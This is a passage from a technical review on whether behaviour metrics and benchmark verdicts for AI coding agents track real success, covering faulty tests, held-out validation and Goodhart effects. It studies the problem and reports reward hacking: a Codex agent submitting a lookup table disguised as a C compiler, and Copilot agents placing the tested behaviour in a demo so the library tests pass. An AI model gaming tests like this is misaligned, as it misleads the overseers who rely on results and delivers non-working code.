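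The meta-regression does not rule out this explanation. If it is right, whether a higher error rate predicts success or failure should depend on the configuration's resolve rate. Ma and colleagues already have the resolve rates, so they could add them to the regression alongside the framework and model labels. A stronger test would run several models on the same tasks in several frameworks, repeat each run, and compare successful and failed runs on the same task. Zhang and colleagues have runs of this kind, with four attempts per task for every pairing of model and framework, but they analyse completion and cost, not whether error rate or testing predicts success.

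## How a metric stops tracking its target

A behaviour metric can fail to track real success for two reasons. If the benchmark's verdicts are wrong, the metric may never have tracked success as well as it seemed to. A metric that did track success can also stop doing so once someone optimises for it.

### Verdicts that reject correct patches

The audit behind OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified covered 138 of its 500 tasks, the ones that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

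- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and demanded one particular implementation
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked behaviour the task never mentioned
- 5.1% had other faults

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails with an import error. In a SymPy task, the human fix addressed three issues and the tests check all three, but the agent sees only one of them.

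The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked from those that models often fail. The 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the tasks it did not audit may include more.

These tasks distort results most for strong agents. An agent that resolves 75% of the benchmark fails 125 tasks, and up to 82 of those (about two thirds) could be faulty. For an agent that resolves 40%, faulty tasks could make up at most 27% of failures. Comparing a strong agent's successful and failed runs may therefore partly mean comparing sound tasks with faulty ones.

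The real share is lower, because models do pass some of these tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests need a parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the approximate Django version that introduced it. OpenAI treats this as a sign that the model had seen the answer in training. The verdict on such a patch is correct, but an agent whose model has already seen the fix may search less and finish sooner, which would make short runs look more effective than they are.

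OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later found serious faults in that benchmark too, in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

### Verdicts that accept patches maintainers would reject

Tests can also make the opposite error and pass a patch that isn't good enough. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

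That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Without the adjustment, METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the passing agent patches.

How many of these passes count as false depends on the target. Maintainers could reject a patch because it did not fix the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written. A clumsy patch that fixes the bug is a correct pass if the target is a working fix, but a false one if the target is code that a project would merge. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise after a review.

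The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. This need not conflict with OpenAI's audit, which looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, whereas METR looked for cases in which they had. An agent's patch for a task with faulty tests may be wrong anyway. METR's rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 19%, because it is based on only 27 tasks.

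In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied how agents reach a pass by running OpenHands with eight models. For each of 47 tasks, they merged several successful runs into a reference map of known routes to a fix, then scored every run on how much of the map it covered and whether it explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. Of 1,136 passing runs, they rated 20.2% "Ideal", 69.1% "Solid" and 10.7% "Lucky". The share of Lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

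The name "Lucky" is misleading. Scores among passing runs differ only because of behaviour, so the rating does not show that anything is wrong with the patch. Of the 122 Lucky runs, 42 reached a fix through repeated attempts, and 15 took an unusual but valid route. Another 41 (3.6% of all passes) come closest to being false passes, because Sahoo and colleagues describe them as partial fixes that weak tests missed. But they sorted the runs using automatic signals, such as low coverage of the reference map, which cannot establish that a patch is incomplete.

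The 10.7% figure also depends on a rather arbitrary cutoff. The researchers chose it because it separated passes from failures on one score, then applied it to a second score built from different components.

Using these ratings to validate a behaviour metric would be circular. A lack of testing itself lowers a run's rating, so test share would appear to predict quality even if testing had no effect on the patches.

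### What wrong verdicts do to an effect

The damage depends on whether the errors are related to the behaviour. Two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that the benchmark passes, and specificity is the share of truly failed runs that it fails. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are the same in runs with and without the behaviour. Subtracting one measured rate from the other then gives

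measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, the measured difference between two success rates is 0.75 times the true difference. True success rates of 60% and 50% appear as 65% and 57.5%, so a difference of 10 points shrinks to 7.5. We would need about 1.8 times as many runs to detect it (1/0.75²).

The rank-biserial correlation shrinks in a similar way. It is multiplied by the share of passes that are genuine plus the share of failures that are genuine, minus 1. If 80% of passes and 90% of failures are genuine, that factor is 0.7, and a true r of +0.46 appears as +0.32, the published average for turn count.

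Such errors make a metric look weaker than it is. They cannot reverse its direction unless the verdicts are worse than chance, so they cannot explain the even split on error rate.

A poor enough label can hide an effect completely. A team without tests might count a run as successful whenever the agent submits a patch. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) compared submission with the benchmark's verdict for four models on mini-swe-agent, with each model run five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. No run can resolve a task without submitting a patch, so this label has a sensitivity of 100% and the factor equals its specificity. The last column is calculated from Mehta's rounded rates, assuming the benchmark's verdicts are correct.

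| Model | Submitted a patch | Resolved | Share of a true difference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 0% |

For GPT-5, no behaviour metric could show any association with this label, however well it predicted real success.

Errors that are related to the behaviour are more dangerous, because they can reverse the direction of its measured association with success. In this invented example, the behaviour slightly lowers true success, but runs with it get more false passes.

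| | With the behaviour | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 50% | 55% |
| True failure | 50% | 45% |
| Share of failures that pass anyway | 20% | 5% |
| False passes, as a share of all runs | 10% | 2% |
| Measured success | 60% | 57% |

A harmful behaviour now appears to help. In this example, its apparent effect reverses once more than 14.5% of the failures with the behaviour pass anyway.

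Rerunning the example from the issue after every edit until it works may be one such behaviour. In the SymPy crash described earlier, the benchmark's test uses the same expression as the issue, so a patch that handled only that expression would pass. Agents that work this way may produce more false passes than agents that look for the general cause.

Errors in pass/fail results can most easily create or reverse weak effects. The average effect of testing after an edit corresponds to a difference of about 1.7 percentage points in resolve rate. If true success were 50% with or without such a test, false passes would only have to be 3.4 points more common among failures with a test than among those without one to produce that difference. Turn count has a much larger effect, so reversing it would take a much larger difference in error rates.

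Questionable passes are unevenly spread across models and tasks. METR found that GPT-5's patches had more code-quality problems than those of Anthropic's models, and ten tasks accounted for 63.1% of the Lucky passes in Sahoo and colleagues' data. Neither study tests whether false passes are associated with a particular behaviour within one configuration. METR took its patches from runs by Epoch AI, so one way to test this would be to match the maintainers' decisions to the logs of those runs.

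### When the metric becomes a target

A metric can stop predicting success when someone optimises it, even if every verdict is right. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure.

Suppose a developer tells the agent in the invented eight-turn run to keep its error rate low. The original rate of 0.25 came from two failing tests, each of which led to another edit. The easiest way to follow the instruction is to skip the tests, so the agent searches, reads the file, makes its first edit and submits. Its error rate falls to zero, but the first edit was wrong, so the bug remains.

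The agent could also keep both failing tests and add eight harmless file reads, which would halve the error rate to 0.125. Or it could read the code more carefully and get the edit right the first time, which is what the developer wanted. All three lower the error rate. The metric may have looked sound in old logs because those agents had no reason to avoid errors, so a low rate usually meant that little had gone wrong.

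Other behaviour measures are just as easy to satisfy. An agent can lower its turn count by chaining commands or raise its test share with tests that check nothing.

### Evidence from optimised test scores

Most of the evidence on optimisation in coding agents concerns test scores. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to build, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each program, the agent could repeatedly run a set of visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. A second set, which the agent never saw, checked the same features in combination. The study uses the gap between the two pass rates to measure how far the agent worked to pass the visible tests instead of meeting the specification.

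Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to be larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The clearest case is a C compiler written by Codex. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search favoured higher visible scores, so it chose the table.

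Most gaps are harder to interpret. The hidden tests are more difficult because they combine features, so an honest but limited agent would also do worse on them. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues treat any gap as gaming, but report that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that did not work together. When they added combined features to the visible tests, the gap for an SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, while the gap for the C compiler grew by 25. The gap hardly changed for several other programs, which suggests those combinations were simply hard to build.

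In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) avoid this problem by checking the structure of the delivered code as well as its behaviour. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour in a demo application. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the suite but not read its code.

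Eleven of those 12 runs passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the suite, and its library passed 161. The six runs without access passed between 148 and 189. But in seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, the demo contained its own copy of some of the behaviour, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. The researchers confirmed this by disabling code in the library. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code.

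Access to the suite also changed whether Claude wrote its own tests. It wrote 10 or 11 test files in each of the three runs without access and none in the six runs with it. Those six runs had perfect scores, so someone who pooled all nine would conclude that writing tests goes with a lower score. There are few runs, but they show how a new target can change a behaviour that isn't part of the target.

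Developers can also overfit the framework. Some systems use logs of past runs to improve a framework automatically. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran one such system, Meta-Harness, on mini-swe-agent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its changes raised the success rate by 2.0 points on the 100 tasks used to find them, but lowered it by 4.1 points on DeepSWE, a different benchmark with 113 tasks.

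On DeepSWE, the changed framework turned failure into success in 12.7% of paired runs and success into failure in 16.8%. The original framework already succeeded 73.2% of the time, so there were far more successes to lose than failures to fix. We can write the net change as

Δ = (1 − p₀)r − p₀q,

where p₀ is the original success rate, r is the share of failures that the change fixes and q is the share of successes that it breaks. At 73.2%, a change has to fix failures at more than 2.7 times the rate at which it breaks successes (0.732/0.268) to do any good. A tweak that looks useful on difficult tasks can therefore do harm on a benchmark where the agent usually succeeds.

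The loss suggests overfitting but doesn't prove it. Xia and colleagues were testing Meta-Harness as a rival to their own method, and their own method's gain on DeepSWE was 3.2 points with a 95% interval from −2.4 to +8.8. If the estimate for Meta-Harness is about as uncertain, its true loss could be zero. The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of task, so some of the changes may be real improvements for tasks in the first benchmark that don't help with tasks in the second. Testing on held-out tasks from the first benchmark would help separate these explanations.

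### Evidence from optimised behaviour metrics

There is much less evidence about what happens when behaviour metrics are optimised. None of these studies tests whether a measure such as error rate still predicts success after agents are trained or selected on it. Sahoo and colleagues suggest using their quality score as a reward in training but have not tried it. A behaviour metric is probably more likely than a test score to stop tracking success, because an agent can lower its error rate by doing less, whereas it has to produce code that does something to pass a test.

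The closest evidence comes from experiments that change a behaviour directly. Mehta told GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before its first edit. The experiments described above did not include this kind of early testing. The average run grew from 10.5 to 17.2 steps, but the resolve rate barely changed, going from 44.4% to 44.0%, a difference of one run in 250. The rate rose by 4 to 6 points in three projects and fell by 8 to 10 points in two others. With 50 runs per project, these changes are two to five runs, so they may well be noise.

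This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result for GPT-5.2, where the behaviour also changed and success did not.

Xia and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed rule can also do harm. Their method detects certain situations during a run and prompts the agent to check its decision against the task's requirements. When they instead told the agent which correction to make in those situations, the success rate on DeepSWE fell from 76.4% to 65.5%, below the 73.2% of the unchanged framework. One of their draft rules told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewer noticed that this would penalise an agent for rightly leaving an unrelated failure alone, and limited the rule to failures caused by the agent's change.

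If a developer gets an agent to show a behaviour in most runs, the metric also becomes harder to check, because few runs without the behaviour remain for comparison. The developer then has to measure success directly to find out whether the change helped.

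## Validation on held-out data

Meta-Harness seemed to improve an agent on the tasks it was tuned on and make it worse on others. A behaviour metric can overfit in the same way if a team chooses the measure, its threshold and its direction using the same runs it later tests them on. Held-out data are runs not used for those choices. Testing on them shows only whether the metric still predicts success under the particular change they contain, such as new tasks or a new framework.

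### What to hold out

Suppose a team has runs of ten agents on 500 tasks and wants to test a rule that runs of more than 60 turns usually fail. If the team holds out a random fifth of the runs, every agent and nearly every task will appear in both the held-out runs and the rest. The rule could pass this test and still not hold for a new agent.

| Held out | What the test covers | What usually stays the same |
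|---|---|---|
| Random runs | more runs like those already seen | everything else |
| Tasks | new issues in familiar projects | projects, agents |
| Repositories | projects with different code and test habits | language, agents |
| Languages | different test programs and error messages | agents |
| Models | a new model in a familiar framework | tasks, framework |
| Frameworks | different tools, prompts and limits | tasks, often models |

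The choice of held-out data should match how the team will use the metric. A team that changes its model every few months but always works on the same codebase needs held-out models more than held-out repositories. A new programming language is a severe test for metrics that depend on text patterns, because a pattern written for Python tracebacks may match nothing in a Java program's output.

The number of held-out units, such as repositories, also matters, and it can be much smaller than the number of runs. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only 12 repositories. Holding out Django removes 231 tasks, almost half of the data, and holding out Flask leaves a single task to test the metric on.

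Holding out both frameworks and tasks uses up data quickly. If a team tunes a metric on half of its frameworks and half of its tasks, and tests it on the other halves, each step uses only a quarter of the runs. The remaining runs pair familiar frameworks with new tasks, or new frameworks with familiar tasks. If the metric fails the test, these runs can help show whether the new frameworks or the new tasks caused the failure.

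### What the largest comparison held out

Ma and colleagues describe their seven yes/no rules as validated on a held-out set. They set the cutoffs for run length, error cascades and late entropy at the medians of the mini-swe-agent runs and held out the 93 configurations on other frameworks. This is a reasonable way to answer their question of whether rules carry over between frameworks. The cutoffs also had little opportunity to overfit, because they were calculated without using data on which runs succeeded.

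The published results do not separate the held-out configurations from the rest. The result for short trajectories covers 103 configurations, and the result for short cascades covers 108. The held-out set contains only 93, so at least 10 of the 103 and at least 15 of the 108 ran on the framework that supplied the cutoff.

The bigger limitation is that both sets use the same 500 tasks. If most fixes in these projects are small, that alone could make short runs correlate with success in nearly every configuration, and the agreement between the sets would be weak evidence about a project whose fixes are large. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for other languages or kinds of work, and they leave replication on other benchmarks to future research.

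Ma and colleagues also did not test the division into stable and unstable measures on new configurations. They have released the effect sizes for each configuration, so someone could partly check this without running any agents. They could classify the measures using half of the frameworks, then count the signs of the effect sizes in the other half. Both halves would still involve the same 500 tasks.

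### Predictors tested on unseen agents

Research on efficient benchmarking tests predictions on unseen agents more directly, although mostly with predictors that combine many features rather than single measures. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses four-fold cross-validation, each time training on 75% of the models and predicting the full benchmark scores of the other 25%.

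It evaluates the predictions by their average error and by how well they rank the models. One ranking measure is Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. An invented example with three agents shows why both kinds of measure are necessary.

| | True resolve rate | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
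| Agent 1 | 70% | 72% | 40% |
| Agent 2 | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| Agent 3 | 72% | 70% | 60% |
| Average error, points | | 1.3 | 21 |
| Kendall's τ | | −1 | +1 |

Predictor A predicts the scores almost exactly but ranks the agents in reverse order, while Predictor B ranks them correctly but gets every score badly wrong. Guessing 71% for all three agents would give an average error of only 0.7 points, so a small error is impressive only if it is smaller than the error from a simple guess like this.

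*EarlyEval* (2026) predicts a run's outcome before the run ends, and tests this on agents that were not in its training data. Some of its features use the task's reference solution. Two of its benchmarks, TerminalBench and Toolathlon, do not publish solutions, so on those it uses only behaviour and text.

Some metrics can't be calculated for a new bug, even if they predict success very well on held-out repositories and languages, because they depend on a fix that doesn't exist yet. One example is the share of the files changed by the human fix that the agent has opened. Such metrics can help explain failures on a benchmark, but they can't be used to monitor an agent at work.

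A predictor can also do well on average over unseen agents but work badly for one of them. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) looked for such cases using a predictor of the *EarlyEval* type without the solution features. The predictor was trained on runs by nine of ten models and tested on runs by the tenth, from a set of 4,989 runs on SWE-bench Verified. It checks each run step by step and stops it as soon as its confidence in either success or failure reaches 95%. If the confidence is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 stopped runs will end as predicted.

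Cao also trained predictors on eight models and applied each one unchanged to the remaining two, so retraining cannot explain any difference between those two. The median difference in calibration error was 1.8 percentage points for predictions of success and 3.9 points for predictions of failure, so a predictor was usually about equally reliable for both models.

The predictions were much worse in two cases. After a correction for differences in success rate, the predictor overestimated GPT-5 mini's chance of success by 13.8 points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by 11.1 points. The error for Claude Opus 4.6 matters more for a monitor that ends runs it predicts will fail, because the monitor would stop more runs that would have succeeded than the predicted probabilities imply.

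Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training models, the selection of tasks and the stopping threshold. But these checks reuse the same runs, so they cannot show that the errors would appear in new ones. Ten models and two kinds of prediction also give 20 errors to choose from, and the largest of them will usually be smaller in new data.

Cao then looked for the same two errors on TerminalBench. The predictor's confidence was never high enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini, and the error for Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the criterion Cao had set in advance. It is therefore unclear whether the errors are characteristic of the models or specific to their runs on SWE-bench Verified. Either way, a developer with one agent should check the predictor on that agent, because a good average across other agents does not guarantee accuracy on that one.

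### New pairings of familiar parts

A developer may want to predict how a model will perform in a framework it has never used, when both have appeared separately in earlier data. *Agent Psychometrics* addresses this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. It divides an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the framework. In the simplest version of such a model, the chance of success is

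P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + f − d)),

where m is the model's ability, f is the framework's contribution and d is the difficulty of the task. *Agent Psychometrics* also uses features of the task, such as the issue text, the repository, the solution and the tests. It reports accurate predictions for new benchmarks and for new pairings of model and framework.

Adding the two parts can fail badly when a model and a framework suit each other unusually well. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek and MiniMax both solved 31.1% of tasks in DeepAgents, and DeepSeek solved 32.2% in OpenCode. From these three scores, the formula would predict 32.2% for MiniMax in OpenCode, but MiniMax solved 62.8%. This is one of the most extreme cases in that experiment, and a formula fitted to many more scores might do better. Still, a test on unseen pairings should report the largest errors as well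 as the average error.

These predictions do not use the agent's behaviour, so they are a useful baseline for measures that do. A team with an estimate of the chance that a given agent will solve a given task can test whether turn count or error rate improves that estimate. Turn count would probably then lose much of its apparent value, because long runs often mean the task is hard.

### Choosing measures before seeing the results

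Besides using held-out data, researchers can protect their results by committing to their measures before they look at the outcomes. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, fixed four features of the trajectory in advance, including whether the agent linked changes in several layers of the program. It analysed 480 runs, three for each combination of model and task, and compared runs only within the same combination.

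The 95% intervals for all four features included zero. In the raw figures, runs with links between several layers reached a speed-up of 1.25 more often than the other runs (39.6% against 26.9%), but some of that gap presumably came from differences between models and tasks.

The null result is not strong evidence that the feature is useless, because the feature varied within only 69 of the 160 combinations and the other 91 could not contribute to the estimate. Researchers should also fix the outcome in advance. In the raw figures, runs with links reached the speed-up more often but were correct less often (80.6% against 88.2%), so a researcher who chose the outcome afterwards could report either an advantage or a disadvantage.

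### How reuse wears out a held-out set

A held-out set is an independent test of a metric only the first time it is used. If a team changes the metric because it did poorly and then tests it again on the same set, the set has begun to influence the choice of metric. This happens even if the team sees only the scores and never looks at individual runs.

Picking the best of many measures can make a useless one look predictive, especially in a small set of runs. With 50 resolved and 50 failed runs, the rank-biserial correlation (r) of a useless measure has a standard error of about 0.116. If a team tries 20 independent useless measures and keeps the best, that measure's r will average about +0.22. This is as large as the average effect of transition entropy, one of the strongest measures in the data from Ma and colleagues. With 250 runs of each kind, the best of the 20 would still average about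 +0.10. In fresh data, either value would fall to around zero.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a solution called the reusable holdout. Instead of seeing the held-out data directly, the analyst sends each question to a program, which calculates the answer on both the tuning data and the held-out data. If the two answers are close, the program returns the one from the tuning data, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a tolerance, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the tolerance, which limits what the analyst can learn from which answer comes back.

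Suppose a measure has an r of +0.22 in the tuning data and +0.20 in the held-out data. The difference is within the tolerance of 0.05, so the program returns the tuning value, +0.22. If the held-out value is −0.01 instead, the program returns something like +0.01, and the analyst learns that the original result was overfitted. Only answers that reveal overfitting use up a fixed budget, so the held-out set can support many more questions.

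The method needs enough data for the noise to be small compared with the effects of interest. That is realistic with thousands of runs but not with five held-out frameworks. A team with so few frameworks should count every check it makes against them, and collect new ones once it has used them to make a decision.

Automatic searches for better frameworks need particular care because a program can try hundreds of changes without anyone keeping count. A safer design splits the tasks into three sets. The search uses the first set to propose changes and the second to pick the best version. The team uses the third set only once, to score the chosen version after the search has finished.

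Behaviour metrics can be useful during such a search. For example, the team could reject any change that makes the agent stop running tests, even if the resolve rate on the search tasks goes up. The team should still use results on the closed tasks to judge whether the new framework is better, because a behaviour that looks good may have no effect on success. The closed tasks should be private if possible, since the models' training data may include public solutions.

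### A procedure for one metric

A good candidate for a full test is the share of turns with a failed tool call, which no large comparison has examined separately.

The team starts by writing down the metric's definition and the direction of its expected correlation with success. A turn counts if the framework rejects the call, for example because the tool does not exist or the arguments are malformed. Failing tests and crashes in the agent's code do not count. The team predicts that successful runs have a lower share of these turns, with an r of at least +0.1 within each configuration. It also decides which runs to include, how to measure success and what result would make it drop the metric.

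The team tunes the text patterns and any threshold on a few frameworks. The parser must also handle the other frameworks' logs, because rejected calls are recorded differently in each. The team can check the parser's labels by hand, as long as the checker cannot see which runs succeeded.

The next step is to calculate r in five frameworks not used for tuning. If the sign of r were random in each framework, all five signs would match the prediction 3% of the time (1/2⁵). If no direction had been predicted in advance, the relevant figure would be 6%, the chance that all five signs are the same. At least four signs would match the prediction 19% of the time, so four matches out of five would be weak evidence that the prediction is right.

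This calculation requires the frameworks to be independent. If five frameworks all run the same model on the same tasks, their results could agree because of behaviour specific to that model. The team should therefore use different model families where it can, and ideally different tasks as well.

A sound metric can also fail this test if the team has too few runs. The table gives approximate chances, assuming the true effect is the same in every framework and half the runs succeed.

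| True r | Runs per framework | Right sign in one framework | Right sign in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 100 | 81% | 34% |
| +0.1 | 500 | 97% | 87% |
| +0.2 | 100 | 96% | 81% |
| +0.2 | 500 | over 99% | over 99% |

Real effects also differ between configurations. If frameworks agreed as often as the configurations with a measurable effect did in the data from Ma and colleagues, turn count would pass the five-framework test about 84% of the time, self-loop rate 42% and error rate 3%. Testing ten frameworks and requiring at least nine to agree would be better, because a useless metric would pass only 1% of the time and turn count about 95%.

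The team should also compare the size of the effects with the minimum it set at the start, because effects can have matching signs and still be too small to be useful. If the signs differ or the effects fall below the minimum, the team should retire the metric. Changing its definition and testing again on the same five frameworks would turn them into tuning data.

### Checks after a model change

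A metric that passes validation still needs checking whenever the model or framework changes. The team can keep a fixed sample of old logs with hand-checked labels to test whether parser changes have altered the numbers. It can also keep a fixed set of reference tasks and rerun them with each new model.

The new runs need some hand-checked labels, because a labelling rule can fail on a new model even when its results on old logs haven't changed, as with Claude Opus 5's shift to `sed -n`.

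On the reference tasks, the team compares the metric with an independent measure of quality, such as the verdict of a reviewer who sees the patch but not the log.

Small samples can reveal only a large drop in the metric's correlation with success. If half the runs succeed, the team would need about 520 runs before the model change and 520 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in r from +0.2 to zero. With 100 runs before and 100 after, r would have to fall by about 0.46 for the same chance of detection. Most teams will therefore have to combine results from several model changes, or treat the metric as unconfirmed for the new model until they have enough runs.

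Passing all these checks does not make the metric safe to optimise for, because the runs come from agents that were under no pressure to avoid failed tool calls.

### A label fault shared by both sets

The most serious gap in the procedure is that it cannot detect label errors shared by the tuning data and the held-out data. If weak tests accept wrong patches more often when the agent shows a certain behaviour, that behaviour can appear helpful in every framework, and all five signs would then agree but be wrong. Adding frameworks would only make the false result look more certain, and a new benchmark would not help if its tests had the same weakness.

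A team can look for this fault by asking reviewers to judge a sample of passing patches from runs with and without the behaviour. In the invented example from the previous section, where a harmful behaviour appeared to help, about 17% of passes with the behaviour were false, compared with 4% of the others. Reviewers would need to judge about 85 passing patches from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more in practice because reviewers make mistakes.
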